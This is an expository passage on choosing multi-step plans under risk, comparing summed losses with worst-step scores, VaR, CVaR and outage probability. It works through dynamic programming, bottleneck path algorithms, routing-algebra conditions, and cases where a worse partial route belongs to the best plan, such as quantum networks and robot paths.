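# Choosing the safest multi-step plan when risk is set by the worst step

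## Plans, step losses and the rules that combine them

Risk-sensitive planning studies how to choose a course of action when bad outcomes matter more than the average one. Typically, the planner looks for the least risky of several sequences of steps that reach the same goal. For example, a robot may be able to take either of two corridors, or a question-answering program may be able to use either of two data sources. Any step can go wrong, with varying severity.

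The meaning of "least risk" depends on how the step losses are combined into a single score. The score can be their sum, the largest of them, or the chance that any of them exceeds a limit. This choice also affects the computation. Dynamic programming, the standard method for finding a best plan without trying every plan, is exact for ordinary sums. For other scores, it may still be exact, may need more information, or may return the wrong plan.

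### A drone with two routes

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives the example of a drone that has to fly from room S to room F through either room A or room B. Four trained controllers, which the paper calls agents, fly one leg each: S to A, A to F, S to B and B to F. The loss of a leg is the negative of the smallest distance between the drone's trajectory and any obstacle, so a leg that comes no closer than half a metre to an obstacle has a loss of −0.5, and a leg that grazes a wall has a loss of 0.

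Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through A clears the obstacles by 2 metres on the first leg and 0.1 metres on the second, while the route through B clears them by 1 metre on both. If each leg's loss is minus its clearance, the losses sum to −2.1 for A and −2.0 for B. Addition therefore ranks A as safer, although it takes the drone within ten centimetres of a wall. The sums don't correspond to any distance in the building. Addition also favours detours, because every extra leg that stays clear of the obstacles has a negative loss and lowers the total. Taking the larger loss on each route instead gives −0.1 for A and −1 for B, which ranks B as safer. This loss is minus the smallest clearance of the whole flight, which is what a safety requirement is about.

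In the simulated version of the example, Shabadi and Alur made the obstacles larger on one route than on the other. The drone can complete both routes with probability 1, so a planner that only maximises the chance of success has no basis for choosing between them, but the worst-step loss differs between them. In their second example, one language-model agent fetches literacy figures from UNESCO or the World Bank and another writes the script that plots them. Each agent's loss is the amount of invented information in its output, and the pair's loss is again the larger of the two.

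Shabadi and Alur call the sum the natural choice when the losses are costs, and most existing work on risk-sensitive planning uses it. Ten minutes on one leg and ten on the next make twenty, and fuel and money add up the same way. A useful test is whether the loss from one step is still there when the next one begins. Another of their simulations includes both cases. A player carries a box on battery power, drops it, gets a full recharge and then carries a second box. Time adds up within each carry, even when two agents share it, but only the longer of the two carries counts because the battery starts full each time.

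### The scoring rules

A *plan* is a sequence of steps fixed in advance. It can be drawn as a path through a graph from a start node to a goal node, with one edge for each step. A *policy* is a rule that chooses each step after seeing what has happened so far. The drone's route is a plan because the order of the controllers does not change during the flight, even though each controller steers in response to the drone's position. A *step loss* is a number for how badly one step violates a requirement, with higher numbers meaning worse violations.

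Five scores recur in the literature:

- the sum of the step losses;
- the worst-step score, or bottleneck score, which is the largest step loss in the plan;
- the outage probability, which is the chance that at least one step loss exceeds a stated limit;
- the value-at-risk (VaR) at level α, which is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α;
- the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average loss in the worst α share of outcomes.

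When step losses are random, their sum and the worst step are random too, so each must be summarised by a number such as its mean, VaR or CVaR. The VaR of the worst step is the limit that the plan breaks with a chosen probability, whereas the outage probability is the chance that the plan breaks a given limit. In the drone simulation, the estimated VaR at level 0.1 was −0.330, so about nine flights in ten along the chosen route stayed at least 0.33 distance units away from every obstacle.

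A two-step plan is enough to compute all of the combining rules. In this example, the first step has a loss of 1 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1. The second step's loss is independent of the first and is 2 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05.

| First step | Second step | Probability | Sum | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.855 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.095 | 8 | 6 |
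| 1 | 10 | 0.045 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.005 | 16 | 10 |

The expected sum is 3.9 and the expected worst step is 2.78. With a limit of 5, the plan stays within bounds only in the first row, so the outage probability is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. The VaR of the worst step at level 0.1 is the smallest value that covers at least 90% of the probability. A value of 2 covers 85.5% and a value of 6 covers 95%, so the VaR is 6. The worst 10% of outcomes consist of 5% with a loss of 10 and 5% with a loss of 6, so the CVaR is their average, 8.

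The last figure depends on how CVaR is defined. Textbooks and papers often define it as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. This equals the average over the worst α share of outcomes when the loss varies continuously, but it may not when the loss takes only a few discrete values. Here the conditional definition includes all of the 9.5% of outcomes with a loss of 6 and gives about 7.38. The definition that is safe to use in both cases, which Shabadi and Alur also give, is the average of the VaR over all levels between 0 and α.

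Compare this with a second plan, whose two steps each have a loss of exactly 4.

| Score | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 3.9 | 8 |
| Expected worst step | 2.78 | 4 |
| Outage probability, limit 5 | 0.145 | 0 |
| VaR of the worst step, level 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| CVaR of the worst step, level 0.1 | 8 | 4 |

The first plan is better on both averages but worse on every tail measure. VaR and CVaR can also diverge. If the rare loss of 10 were a loss of 1,000, the first plan's VaR at level 0.1 would still be 6, but its CVaR would rise to 503.

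### Dynamic programming on a small graph

Scoring every plan and taking the one with the lowest score works well when there are few plans, and Shabadi and Alur do this to check their own method. But k successive choices between two options give 2^k plans. One of their test problems, a point moving through a grid of rooms, has four such choices in a row, which makes 16 plans on a graph of 13 nodes. Thirty choices would make more than a billion plans on a graph of only 91 nodes and 120 edges. If the losses are random and can be estimated only from trial runs, each plan needs its own batch of runs. Shabadi and Alur use 10,000 runs per plan.

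Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, works on the edges instead of the full list of plans. It relies on the principle of optimality. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) explains to students that one can find the optimal solution by combining optimal solutions to sub-problems.

This example has four nodes, S, A, B and F, with known step losses: 2 from S to A, 5 from S to B, 1 from A to B, 8 from A to F and 6 from B to F. A path's score is the sum of its step losses. The method visits each node after all its predecessors.

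1. The only way to A is directly from S, so the best total at A is 2.
2. One can reach B directly for 5, or through A for 2 + 1 = 3. The method keeps the 3 and drops the direct route.
3. One can reach F from A for 2 + 8 = 10, or from B for 3 + 6 = 9. The best plan is S, A, B, F, with a total of 9.

In general, the best total at a node is the minimum, over all its predecessors, of the predecessor's best total plus the loss of the connecting step. The method's record at a node is called a *label*, which here consists of the value 3 and the route that gives it. The work grows with the number of edges, so the longer example would need about 120 additions even though it has a billion plans.

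The method dropped the plan S, B, F at B, before computing its total. It saves work only by dropping plans early like this. Dropping the plan is justified because whatever follows B adds the same amount to both beginnings, so a beginning with a total of 3 stays better than one with a total of 5.

That holds only if a step adds the same amount to the total whatever came before it, which is not true of every total. *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences* (2014) studies how to choose a set of requirements to give up, with the lowest total preference value, so that a path to the goal opens. Giving up a requirement removes it from every edge, so the amount a later step adds depends on the earlier ones. The decision version of that problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time.

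### Weak and strict forms of optimal substructure

The example involves two properties. *Order preservation*, called isotonicity in the routing literature, means that adding the same step to two partial plans never reverses which is better. *Optimal substructure* means that one can build a best plan by extending best partial plans. Optimal substructure usually follows from order preservation.

If we score each plan in the same graph by its worst step, S, A, F scores 8. S, B, F and S, A, B, F tie for best at 6, because the step from B to F is worse than any step before it. But going directly from S to B is not the best way to reach B, since its worst step is 5 and the worst step through A is only 2. So a best plan can contain a part that is not itself best, even when another best plan is made entirely of best parts.

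Optimal substructure has a weak form, in which at least one best plan consists of best partial plans, and a strict form, in which every best plan does. *The Determination of the Path with Minimum-Cost Norm Value* (Paixão, Martins and colleagues, 2003) states the strict form as "Every optimal path is formed from optimal subpaths". A sum of step losses has the strict form, but the worst-step score has only the weak one.

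Cheng (2017), in *Extended Dijkstra algorithm and Moore-Bellman-Ford algorithm*, traces the two forms to two strengths of order preservation. If adding the same step to two beginnings always keeps the strictly better one strictly better, and keeps ties tied, then every best path has best beginnings. If the better beginning may become tied but never worse, then some best path has best beginnings at every node along it. Cheng needs extra conditions to rule out problems caused by cycles, but these conditions are unnecessary on a graph without cycles. Addition meets the stronger requirement. For example, losses of 2 and 5 become 8 and 11 after a step of 6. Taking the maximum meets only the weaker requirement, because the same step turns both losses into 6.

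This distinction predates the routing work. Bellman's principle says that whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must be optimal for the situation that results. Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, objected that his justification was not mathematically precise and left open which scores the principle covers. They proved it, under some technical conditions, for scores such as sums, in which a better remainder always makes the whole strictly better. For scores such as maxima and minima, in which a better remainder never makes the whole worse but may not improve it, they proved a weaker statement, that replacing the remainder of an optimal plan with the best remainder leaves the score unchanged. One of their examples has three states, and the aim is to collect the largest single reward within 100 steps. The best available reward can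 be collected within three steps from any state, so nearly every early choice belongs to some optimal plan, whereas if rewards were summed, wasted steps would lower the score.

The weak form is enough for finding one best plan. *The optimal path problem* (1999) shows this for labelling algorithms, a family that includes the method above and Dijkstra's algorithm, a shortest-path method that always extends the best unfinished path. However, the weak form does not guarantee that the algorithm will find every best plan. On the four-node graph, the algorithm would drop S, B, F, which has the same worst step as the plan it returns but takes two steps instead of three. Someone who wanted the shortest of the equally safe plans would have to specify that separately. The recursion only has to replace addition with maximum to handle worst-step risk.

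Keeping only the best partial plan can fail when adding the same step to two partial plans reverses their order. Paixão and colleagues give each step a vector of costs and score a path by the Euclidean length of its total vector. In their example, one way to a node has length √10, about 3.16, and another has 2√2, about 2.83, yet the best complete path uses the first. For instance, total costs of (3, 1) and (2, 2) have those lengths, and adding a step that costs (0, 3) changes them to (3, 4) and (2, 5), with lengths 5 and about 5.39. An algorithm that kept only the shorter beginning would have discarded the better plan. *Generic Dijkstra* (2022) states more generally that the standard Dijkstra algorithm cannot solve a problem in which an optimal label need not come from an optimal label. When two labels are not comparable, a node may have to hold a set of labels.

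Furukawa and Iwamoto treat maxima only for known losses, because the recursion on averages generally fails when losses are random. The average worst loss over the remaining steps is not enough information to calculate the average for the whole plan. Suppose the first step has a loss of 5, and the worst loss in the rest of the plan is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The average for the rest is 5, so the recursion takes the larger of 5 and 5, which is 5. But the worst loss in the whole plan is 5 half the time and 10 the other half, which averages 7.5.

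### The union bound

The sum of the steps' separate chances of exceeding the limit is an upper bound on the plan's outage probability. This follows from the union bound, which is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. In the two-step plan above, the first step exceeds the limit of 5 with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is at most 0.15. The exact figure was 0.145. The sum is 0.005 higher because it counts the chance that both steps exceed the limit twice.

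The bound holds whether or not the steps fail independently. If the two steps never failed together, the outage probability would be exactly 0.15. If the second failed only when the first did, the probability would be 0.10, and the bound would be 50% too high. The bound also gets looser when failures are more likely or there are more steps. Ten independent steps with a 1% chance of failure each have a true outage probability of 9.6%, against a bound of 10%. For twenty steps at 5% each, the true probability is about 64%, but the bound is 100%, which gives no information.

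A planner can also use the bound in reverse, by dividing a *risk budget*, the total probability of failure allowed to a plan, among its steps. Suppose the budget is 0.15, with 0.10 for the first step and 0.05 for the second. At these levels, the VaR is 1 for the first step and 2 for the second, so the VaR of the whole plan at level 0.15 is at most 2, the larger of the two. In this case it is exactly 2. An even split of 0.075 each gives VaRs of 6 and 2, and so a valid but looser ceiling of 6. Because the ceiling depends on the split, Shabadi and Alur build their algorithm for agent graphs, in which each edge is an agent, around a search for the best split.

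## Known step losses: minimising the worst step

When the planner knows every step loss in advance, it can find the plan with the lowest worst-step score by using the recursion for sums with maximum in place of addition. If w(u, v) is the loss of the step from u to v, and V(v) is the lowest worst-step score of any plan from the start to v, then V(v) is the minimum of max(V(u), w(u, v)) over all predecessors u of v.

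The rule is exact because a ≤ b implies max(a, c) ≤ max(b, c). A plan whose last step goes from u to v scores the larger of w(u, v) and the score of the part that reaches u. That part scores at least V(u), so the whole plan scores at least max(V(u), w(u, v)), and the best plan to u followed by the same step achieves exactly that score. Scoring plans by their worst step therefore does not by itself prevent dynamic programming from finding the best one.

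The start node needs a value of minus infinity, so that the first step sets the score. A value of 0 would give every route in the drone example a score of 0, because all the losses there are negative.

Suppose a graph has step losses of 2 from S to A, 4 from S to B, 1 from A to C, 8 from A to D, 5 from B to C, 3 from C to D, 9 from C to F and 7 from D to F.

| Node | Ways in | V | Route kept |
|---|---|---|---|
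| A | from S: 2 | 2 | S, A |
| B | from S: 4 | 4 | S, B |
| C | from A: max(2, 1) = 2; from B: max(4, 5) = 5 | 2 | S, A, C |
| D | from A: max(2, 8) = 8; from C: max(2, 3) = 3 | 3 | S, A, C, D |
| F | from C: max(2, 9) = 9; from D: max(3, 7) = 7 | 7 | S, A, C, D, F |

The worst step in the best plan has a loss of 7. A planner that minimised the total loss would instead choose S, A, C, F, which has a total of 12 rather than 13 but includes a step with a loss of 9.

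### Algorithms and their running times

The recursion visits each node after all its predecessors, which is possible only in a graph without cycles. A building whose corridors a robot can use in both directions has cycles, but a modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm works there instead. *Single-Source Bottleneck Path Algorithm Faster than Sorting for Sparse Graphs* (Duan, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) describes it for the *widest path* problem, where network links have capacities and the best path is the one whose smallest capacity is largest. Negating each capacity turns this into the worst-step problem, also known as the *minimax path* problem. In terms of losses, the algorithm runs as follows.

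1. Label the start minus infinity and every other node plus infinity.
2. Take the unfinished node u with the lowest label and mark it finished.
3. For each step from u to an unfinished node v, compute max(label of u, w(u, v)). If this is lower than v's label, make it the new label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the goal is finished.

On the example graph, the algorithm finishes S, A, C, D, B and F in that order. A finished label is final because any other route to that node would go through an unfinished node, whose label is at least as high, and further steps cannot lower a maximum. This argument holds for losses of any sign, whereas the same argument for sums requires that no loss is negative.

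The threshold method needs only a test of whether one node can be reached from another. The planner picks a limit, deletes every step with a higher loss and checks whether a path to the goal remains. The lowest limit that leaves a path is the best worst-step score. *Bottleneck flows in networks* (Punnen and Zhang, 2007) reviews a version that finds this limit by binary search. The example graph has eight different losses, and the search takes three tests. A limit of 4 leaves A, B, C and D reachable but not F, a limit of 7 leaves F reachable, and a limit of 5 does not, so the best score is 7. No plan can do better because the only steps into F have losses of 7 and 9.

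If the robot can take every step in either direction at the same loss, a minimum spanning tree contains a path with the lowest possible worst step between every pair of nodes. This tree connects all the nodes at the lowest total loss. Kruskal's algorithm builds it by going through the steps from the lowest loss to the highest and keeping each one unless it would close a cycle. In the example, it keeps the steps with losses 1, 2, 3 and 4, skips the 5 between B and C, and keeps the 7. If another route between two nodes used only losses below the worst one on their tree path, the algorithm would have joined the two nodes before it reached that worst step.

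In the table below, n is the number of nodes and m is the number of steps. O(m) means the work grows at most in proportion to m.

| Task | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles, one start to all nodes | recursion | O(m) |
| Directed, one start to all nodes | modified Dijkstra | O(m + n log n) |
| Directed, one start to all nodes | Duan and colleagues | O(m √(log n)) on average |
| Directed, one start to one goal | repeated splitting by thresholds | O(m log* n) |
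| Undirected, one start to one goal | thresholds with merging | O(m) |

The function log* n counts how many times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it down to 1, and is at most 5 for any graph that a computer could store. The merging algorithm in the last row first tests whether the half of the steps with the lowest losses connects the start to the goal. If it does, the algorithm discards the other half. Otherwise, it merges the nodes that the lower half connects and continues with the upper half. Each round halves the number of steps, so the total work stays below a fixed multiple of m. Merging is not valid in a directed graph, because a path from u to v does not guarantee a path back.

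Dijkstra's algorithm finishes nodes in order of their scores, so it also sorts them, and sorting n numbers by comparison takes on the order of n log n operations. Duan and colleagues avoid a full sort by drawing a random sample of losses to use as limits, finding which two limits each node's score lies between, and repeating the procedure within each interval. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025) later used a similar partition to minimise the sum of losses, with a running time of O(m log^(2/3) n).

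### Ties and the ordered comparison

In the example graph, the plan S, B, C, D, F has a worst step of 7, the same as the plan found above, even though it reaches C by steps of 4 and 5 when steps of 2 and 1 were available. The threshold method could return either plan, because every step in both is within the limit.

The recursion avoids the worse plan here only because the risky part comes before the 7. If every plan had to begin with a step of 7, and the worst step after that could be either 2 or 5, both kinds of plan would have a label of 7 at the goal, and the recursion might return either. Running it backwards from the goal would cause the same problem for plans that differ before the 7.

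The fix is to compare plans by their worst step, then by their second worst, and so on. The planner sorts each plan's losses from highest to lowest and prefers the plan with the smaller loss at the first place where the lists differ. If one list ends before they differ, the shorter one is better. This puts (7, 3, 2, 1) ahead of (7, 5, 4, 3). *A Greedy and Distributable Approach to the Lexicographic Bottleneck Assignment Problem* (2020) applies the same comparison to assignments, which match the members of one group with those of another, and ranks (5, 3, 3, 3) ahead of (5, 4, 3, 2). The two lists have the same sum and maximum, so neither score separates them. The paper also notes that two solutions may have the same largest loss on different pairings, so a greedy method that commits to the worst pairing first can end up with the wrong solution.

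Adding the same step to two plans preserves this order. The order depends on how many steps each plan has at each loss value. The better plan is the one with fewer steps at the largest value where these counts differ. A common step raises the same count by one in both plans, so the differences between the counts don't change and the same plan is still better. Plans with identical counts remain tied.

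The ordered comparison therefore has the strict form of optimal substructure that the plain worst-step score lacks. The proof doesn't depend on where in the plan the common steps lie, so every stretch of a best plan is a best way to get between its two end nodes. Adding a step always makes a plan worse, even if the step's loss is negative.

Karczmarz, Nadara and Sokołowski (2025), in *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Work-Depth Tradeoffs for Directed SSSP*, point out that an ordinary sum gives the same ranking if all the losses are different. The losses are numbered from lowest to highest, and the step with number j gets a weight of 2^j. Each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, so when two plans differ, the plan with the highest-numbered step they don't share has the larger total. In the example, the losses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 get the numbers 1 to 8. The plan through A, C and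 D has a total weight of 4 + 2 + 8 + 64 = 78, and the plan through B, C and D has a total weight of 16 + 32 + 8 + 64 = 120.

When several steps have the same loss, powers of 2 can give the wrong answer. Three steps with number 3 weigh 24 and one step with number 4 weighs 16, although the three are better in the ordered comparison. Using powers of a base larger than the number of steps in any plan fixes this, but the weights become very long numbers. Karczmarz and colleagues instead store each plan's losses in a binary tree, which has one leaf for each loss value in the plan and records there how many times the value occurs. Adding a step changes one branch, and comparing two plans takes a single descent through their trees to find the highest loss on which they differ, so both operations take roughly log m time.

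If the losses in an undirected graph are all different, the minimum spanning tree gives the best plan in the ordered comparison. Among the steps that appear in only one of two rival routes, the one with the largest loss also has the largest loss on some cycle, and Kruskal's algorithm never keeps such a step.

### Conditions from routing algebra

According to *Routing in Non-Isotonic Quantum Networks* (2025), a version of Dijkstra's algorithm finds optimal paths for any score that is isotonic (order-preserving) and monotonic, whether or not the score is a sum. For losses, monotonic means that extending a path never improves its score. The worst-step score has both properties.

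The same paper notes, however, that some authors define isotonicity with a strict inequality, which the worst-step score fails. A source that calls the score non-isotonic may be using this strict definition, so the label does not necessarily mean that the recursion fails. Cheng assumes the strict version in his proof for the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which updates every label repeatedly instead of finishing nodes one at a time. That assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since *Parallel Metric Tree Embedding based on an Algebraic View on Moore-Bellman-Ford* (2015) applies the same kind of algorithm to widest paths.

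After h rounds, that algorithm gives the best score among plans of at most h steps, which is useful when shorter plans are preferable. In the example, the best plan of at most three steps has a worst step of 8, and allowing a fourth step lowers this to 7.

Daggitt and Griffin (2021), in *Formally Verified Convergence of Policy-Rich DBF Routing Protocols*, state order preservation as an equation called distributivity, which requires that choosing the better of two routes and then extending it gives the same result as extending both and then choosing. For the worst step, the equation is max(min(a, b), c) = min(max(a, c), max(b, c)), which holds for all numbers. If distributivity fails but extensions never improve a route, Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees only locally optimal routes, meaning that each node has the best route available through its neighbours' current routes, which may not be the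 best in the network.

Routers that compute routes by exchanging messages need a stricter condition, that every extension makes a route strictly worse. Suppose router X reaches a destination over a link with a loss of 7, and its neighbour Y reaches the destination through X over a link with a loss of 3. Both routers have a score of 7. If X's link breaks and X then receives Y's old score, X computes max(7, 3) = 7 and sends its traffic to Y, which sends it back. The score stays at 7 with each further exchange. If losses were summed instead, each exchange would add 3, and the routers could detect the fault from the rising total.

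Some protocols attach the full route to each message, which exposes loops like this one. Daggitt and Griffin report that Sobrinho had already proved that, even for these protocols, strict worsening is the weakest condition that guarantees convergence on every network. Daggitt and Griffin extended the guarantee to protocols that exchange only scores, provided the number of possible scores is finite, and checked their proofs by computer. A single planner with the whole graph in memory does not need strict worsening, but the ordered comparison satisfies it anyway because every added step makes a plan worse.

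### Axioms that single out the worst step

Lev, Tennenholtz and Zohar (2016), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Routing*, approached the score from the other direction and asked which requirements on a routing rule leave the worst step as the only option. They call this rule weakest-link routing. Converted from capacities to losses, their five axioms are:

- removing a step changes only the routes that used it;
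- multiplying all losses by the same positive number changes no route;
- adding the same number to all losses changes no route;
- a step drops out once its loss is high enough, provided that the network can do without it;
- when there are two alternative routes, changing a step that is not the worst on its route does not affect the choice, as long as it does not become the worst.

They proved that a rule with all five properties must be weakest-link routing, and that dropping any one of them lets in other rules.

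Sums violate the third axiom. If every loss in the example falls by 2, the totals of the three-step and four-step plans change from 12 and 13 to 6 and 5, so the choice between them reverses. Adding losses therefore requires a scale with a fixed zero. The worst-step score only requires ranking the steps by loss, because any rescaling that keeps the losses in the same order leaves the same plans best.

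The fifth axiom is the contentious one. If two routes have step losses of (9, 1) and (7, 2), the second is better by both total loss and worst step. If the 2 rises to 6, the second route's total grows from 9 to 13, so a planner using sums switches to the first route, but weakest-link routing stays with the second because its worst step is still 7. For shortest-path routing, Lev and colleagues replace this axiom with the requirement that adding the same amount to one step on each route must not change the choice. Someone who finds that requirement more reasonable should add losses rather than minimise the worst step.

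Their formal wording of the fifth axiom is broader than the version above. It also allows the 7 to rise to 10, which changes the weakest-link rule's choice, so that rule satisfies only the narrower version. The ordered comparison violates even the narrower version, because it uses the second-worst step to break ties.

### Steps that are nearly as bad

One objection to the worst-step score is that it ignores how many other steps are almost as bad as the worst one. Suppose one plan has ten steps with a loss of 6.9 each, and another has one step with a loss of 7 and nine with a loss of 0. The first plan has the better worst-step score. The ordered comparison also ranks it first, so it doesn't answer the objection. It uses the remaining steps only when the worst losses are exactly equal.

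Whether the first plan is a mistake depends on what the losses measure. Punnen and Zhang give the example of perishable goods that spoil in transit but keep safely at each stop, so only the longest leg matters. They also cite work on joining overlapping aerial photographs. The path is the seam between two images, and each loss is how visible the seam is at that point, so a long, faint seam is better than a short, obvious one. If the losses are exact and harm begins only above some limit, ten steps just below it do no damage. The objection is much stronger when the losses are estimates, because every step near the limit is then another chance of exceeding it. In that case, the outage probability is the better score.

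A planner with known losses can also take near-worst steps into account and keep the recursion, for example by rounding the losses before making the ordered comparison. After rounding to whole numbers, the first plan has ten steps at 7 and the second has one, so the planner chooses the second. However, rounding treats losses of 6.6 and 7.4 as equal and losses of 7.4 and 7.6 as different, even though 7.4 is closer to 7.6 than to 6.6.

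If no loss is negative, another way is to raise each loss to a power and add the results. The score is still a sum, so ordinary dynamic programming applies. With cubes, the first plan scores about 3,285 and the second 343. Higher powers give more weight to the worst step, but in this example the power has to exceed about 160 before the first plan has the lower score.

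## When a worse beginning belongs to the best plan

Adding the same next step to two partial plans can reverse their ranking under many practical scores, though not under the worst-step score. This can happen when a score combines the worst step with the plan's length, or speed with quality, or when earlier steps make a later step score worse.

### Width and length together

Marla, Varshney and colleagues (2019), in *Short and Wide Network Paths*, study networks that send something in pieces along a single route, one piece after another. Their examples include train cars on a railway with few engines and signals in simple nervous systems. A good route has few edges and no very heavy edge, so they score each route by multiplying its number of edges by its largest edge weight, and lower scores are better. If each weight is a step's chance of failure, this product can also serve as a cautious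 measure of risk, because it is never lower than the union bound on the chance that any step fails.

In the example, two routes lead from A to H. One has four edges and a score of 2, so its largest weight is 0.5. The other has three edges. Suppose its largest weight is 1, and the largest weight on the three edges from H to K is also 1.

| Beginning | Edges to H | Largest weight | Score at H | Score at K |
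|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, F, H | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| A, E, G, H | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 × 1 = 6 |

The four-edge route is the better way to reach H, but the best route to K begins with the three-edge one. Once extended from H to K, both routes have a largest weight of 1, so the four-edge route no longer has an advantage in width and is still one edge longer.

Extending two routes by the same edges can reverse the order of their products, but not the order of their edge counts or of their largest weights. The remedy is to record both numbers for each route. One route *dominates* another at the same node if it is no worse on either number and better on at least one. The planner can drop a dominated route, because no extension will make it better than the route that dominates it. At H, neither route dominates the other, so the planner keeps both.

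The algorithm of Marla and colleagues resembles Dijkstra's, except that a node can hold several labels:

1. Give the start node a label with an edge count of 0 and a largest weight of 0.
2. Take the unprocessed label with the lowest product and extend it along every edge that leaves its node. Each extension adds 1 to the edge count and raises the largest weight if the new edge is heavier.
3. At each node reached, delete the dominated labels and merge identical ones.
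4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining label has been extended. The best score at a node is the lowest product among its labels.

If two labels at a node have the same largest weight, the one with fewer edges dominates, and only that one remains. A node therefore holds at most one label for each distinct edge weight in the network. If all weights are whole numbers from 1 to 5, five labels per node are enough, however many routes there are. Marla and colleagues give a running time of O(W² m log n) for a network with W distinct weights, m edges and n nodes. Since W cannot exceed m, the time stays polynomial even if every edge has a different weight.

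The threshold method for the plain worst-step score also works here, with a smaller time bound of O(W m). For each distinct weight, the planner deletes all heavier edges, finds the remaining route with the fewest edges, and multiplies its edge count by that weight. The lowest product is the best score, because one of the weights tried is the best route's largest weight. This works only because one of the two numbers in the score is a maximum.

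### Speed and noise in quantum networks

*Routing in Non-Isotonic Quantum Networks* studies networks in which reversals come from a conflict between speed and quality. These networks supply two distant users with pairs of entangled particles, from which the users can derive a secret encryption key. Photons are often lost in optical fibre. In the paper's model, a photon has a 10% chance of surviving 50 km and a 1% chance of surviving 100 km. Stations called repeaters therefore divide a route into shorter links and join the entangled pairs from neighbouring links into one long-distance pair. Dividing a route makes it faster, but every link adds noise, and noisier pairs yield fewer secret bits. A route's score is its secret-key rate, the number of pairs per second times the number of secret bits per pair. Higher is better, so the equivalent loss is minus this rate.

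The paper's smallest example has two routes from A to C. The direct link produces about 32 secret bits per second (Hz), and the route through B produces about 59 Hz. Extending both routes to D over the same link lowers the direct route's rate to about 13 Hz and the rate through B to exactly 0.

The zero comes from the noise of three links. Each link has a fidelity of 0.94, where 1 means a perfect pair. Even if the repeaters store particles perfectly, the error rate after N links is (1 − 0.92^N)/2. That is 7.7% for two links and 11.07% for three, but the key protocol tolerates only about 11.00%. The three-link route therefore produces no key, however many pairs it delivers. Reversals don't depend on this cut-off, since the paper also reports them in routes whose quality was well above it.

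The loss can be large. On one random network, a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that keeps only one route per node found a route with a key rate of 0.17 Hz, while the best route had a rate of 6.4 Hz.

Keeping a label for each non-dominated combination worked for edge count and width, but it is not guaranteed to find the best route when the labels track speed and quality. The paper found that adding a link can reverse how two partial routes rank on either measure. A repeater that has a pair ready on one side must store it until the other side succeeds, and the pair degrades in storage. The effect of a new link therefore depends on the links already in the route.

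The paper's main methods instead keep a queue of partial routes. Each has a ceiling, a key rate that no completion of that route can exceed. The search repeatedly takes the route with the highest ceiling and extends it. If that route is already complete, the search can stop, because nothing else in the queue can beat it. A partial route's own key rate is a valid ceiling if adding links never raises it. But it ignores the distance still to go, so a route leading away from the destination gets the same priority as one with the same key rate leading towards it.

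BeFS-EXACT, one of the paper's two best-first searches, uses a ceiling that depends on the destination. It calculates this ceiling by assuming that the best number of equally long links covers the remaining distance and that the repeaters next to them have perfect memories. The paper proves that no real completion can do better, so this search always finds the best route, apart from errors in the simulated key rates. Noise also limits how many links the search has to consider. At a fidelity of 0.96, five links produce no key, so the maximum is four.

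BeFS-HEURISTIC puts the memory noise back into the estimate. This guides the search better, but the estimate is no longer a true ceiling, because equal spacing is not always best when memories are imperfect. The search also postpones estimating a partial route while a probably better one is available. It can therefore miss the best route.

The paper also tests two methods that make no assumptions about the score. Simulated annealing adds or removes a random repeater in a complete route and sometimes accepts a worse route to avoid getting stuck. A genetic algorithm joins the beginning of one good route to the end of another. Neither is guaranteed to find the best route, but the user can decide how many routes to try.

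The tests used 1,000 random networks at each size from 1 to 100 repeaters. The main measure of computing effort was the number of key-rate estimates, each a simulation with 10,000 samples. The shortfall in the table is how far a method's key rate fell below the best one found.

| Method | Guaranteed best | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every route | yes | impractical from about 10 repeaters |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | no | shortfall grew with network size |
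| BeFS-EXACT | yes | shortfall near zero |
| BeFS-HEURISTIC | no | shortfall near zero, with fewer estimates than BeFS-EXACT |
| Annealing and genetic search | no | shortfall levelled off after about 25 repeaters, and was lower with more tries |

The average shortfall of the best-first searches peaked at about 1.5%. The researchers attribute this to simulation noise, which is plausible because trying every route gave about the same shortfall. The number of estimates BeFS-HEURISTIC needed grew more slowly than the number of repeaters, but its running time did not stay as low in further tests on 100 to 1,000 repeaters, where comparing partial routes took the most time. The results for Dijkstra's algorithm may be worse than usual, because the researchers chose network settings that had produced stronger reversals in preliminary tests.

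At least one quantum network model doesn't need such methods. In the model Marcello Caleffi proposed in 2017, a route is as fast as its slowest link, so finding the best route is the worst-step problem. Caleffi proposed trying every route because the model violated the strict form of order preservation, but the worst-step problem doesn't require that form.

### Risk that depends on how the robot got there

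Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, define the risk of a path as the probability that the robot crashes or gets stuck before finishing it. They sort hazards by how much of the path affects the risk. The risk from a nearby obstacle depends only on the robot's location. The risk from a sharp turn also depends on the two previous locations. The risk from a trailing tether can depend on the whole path.

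Let r_k(s_0, …, s_i) be the probability that hazard k stops the robot at location s_i, given the path up to that point. The risk of the path P is then

risk(P) = 1 − ∏_i ∏_k (1 − r_k(s_0, …, s_i)).

The robot finishes only if no hazard stops it at any location, so the formula multiplies the chances of getting past each hazard. It assumes the hazards at a location are independent, given the path so far. For example, five hazards with risks of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 give a location a combined risk of about 0.19.

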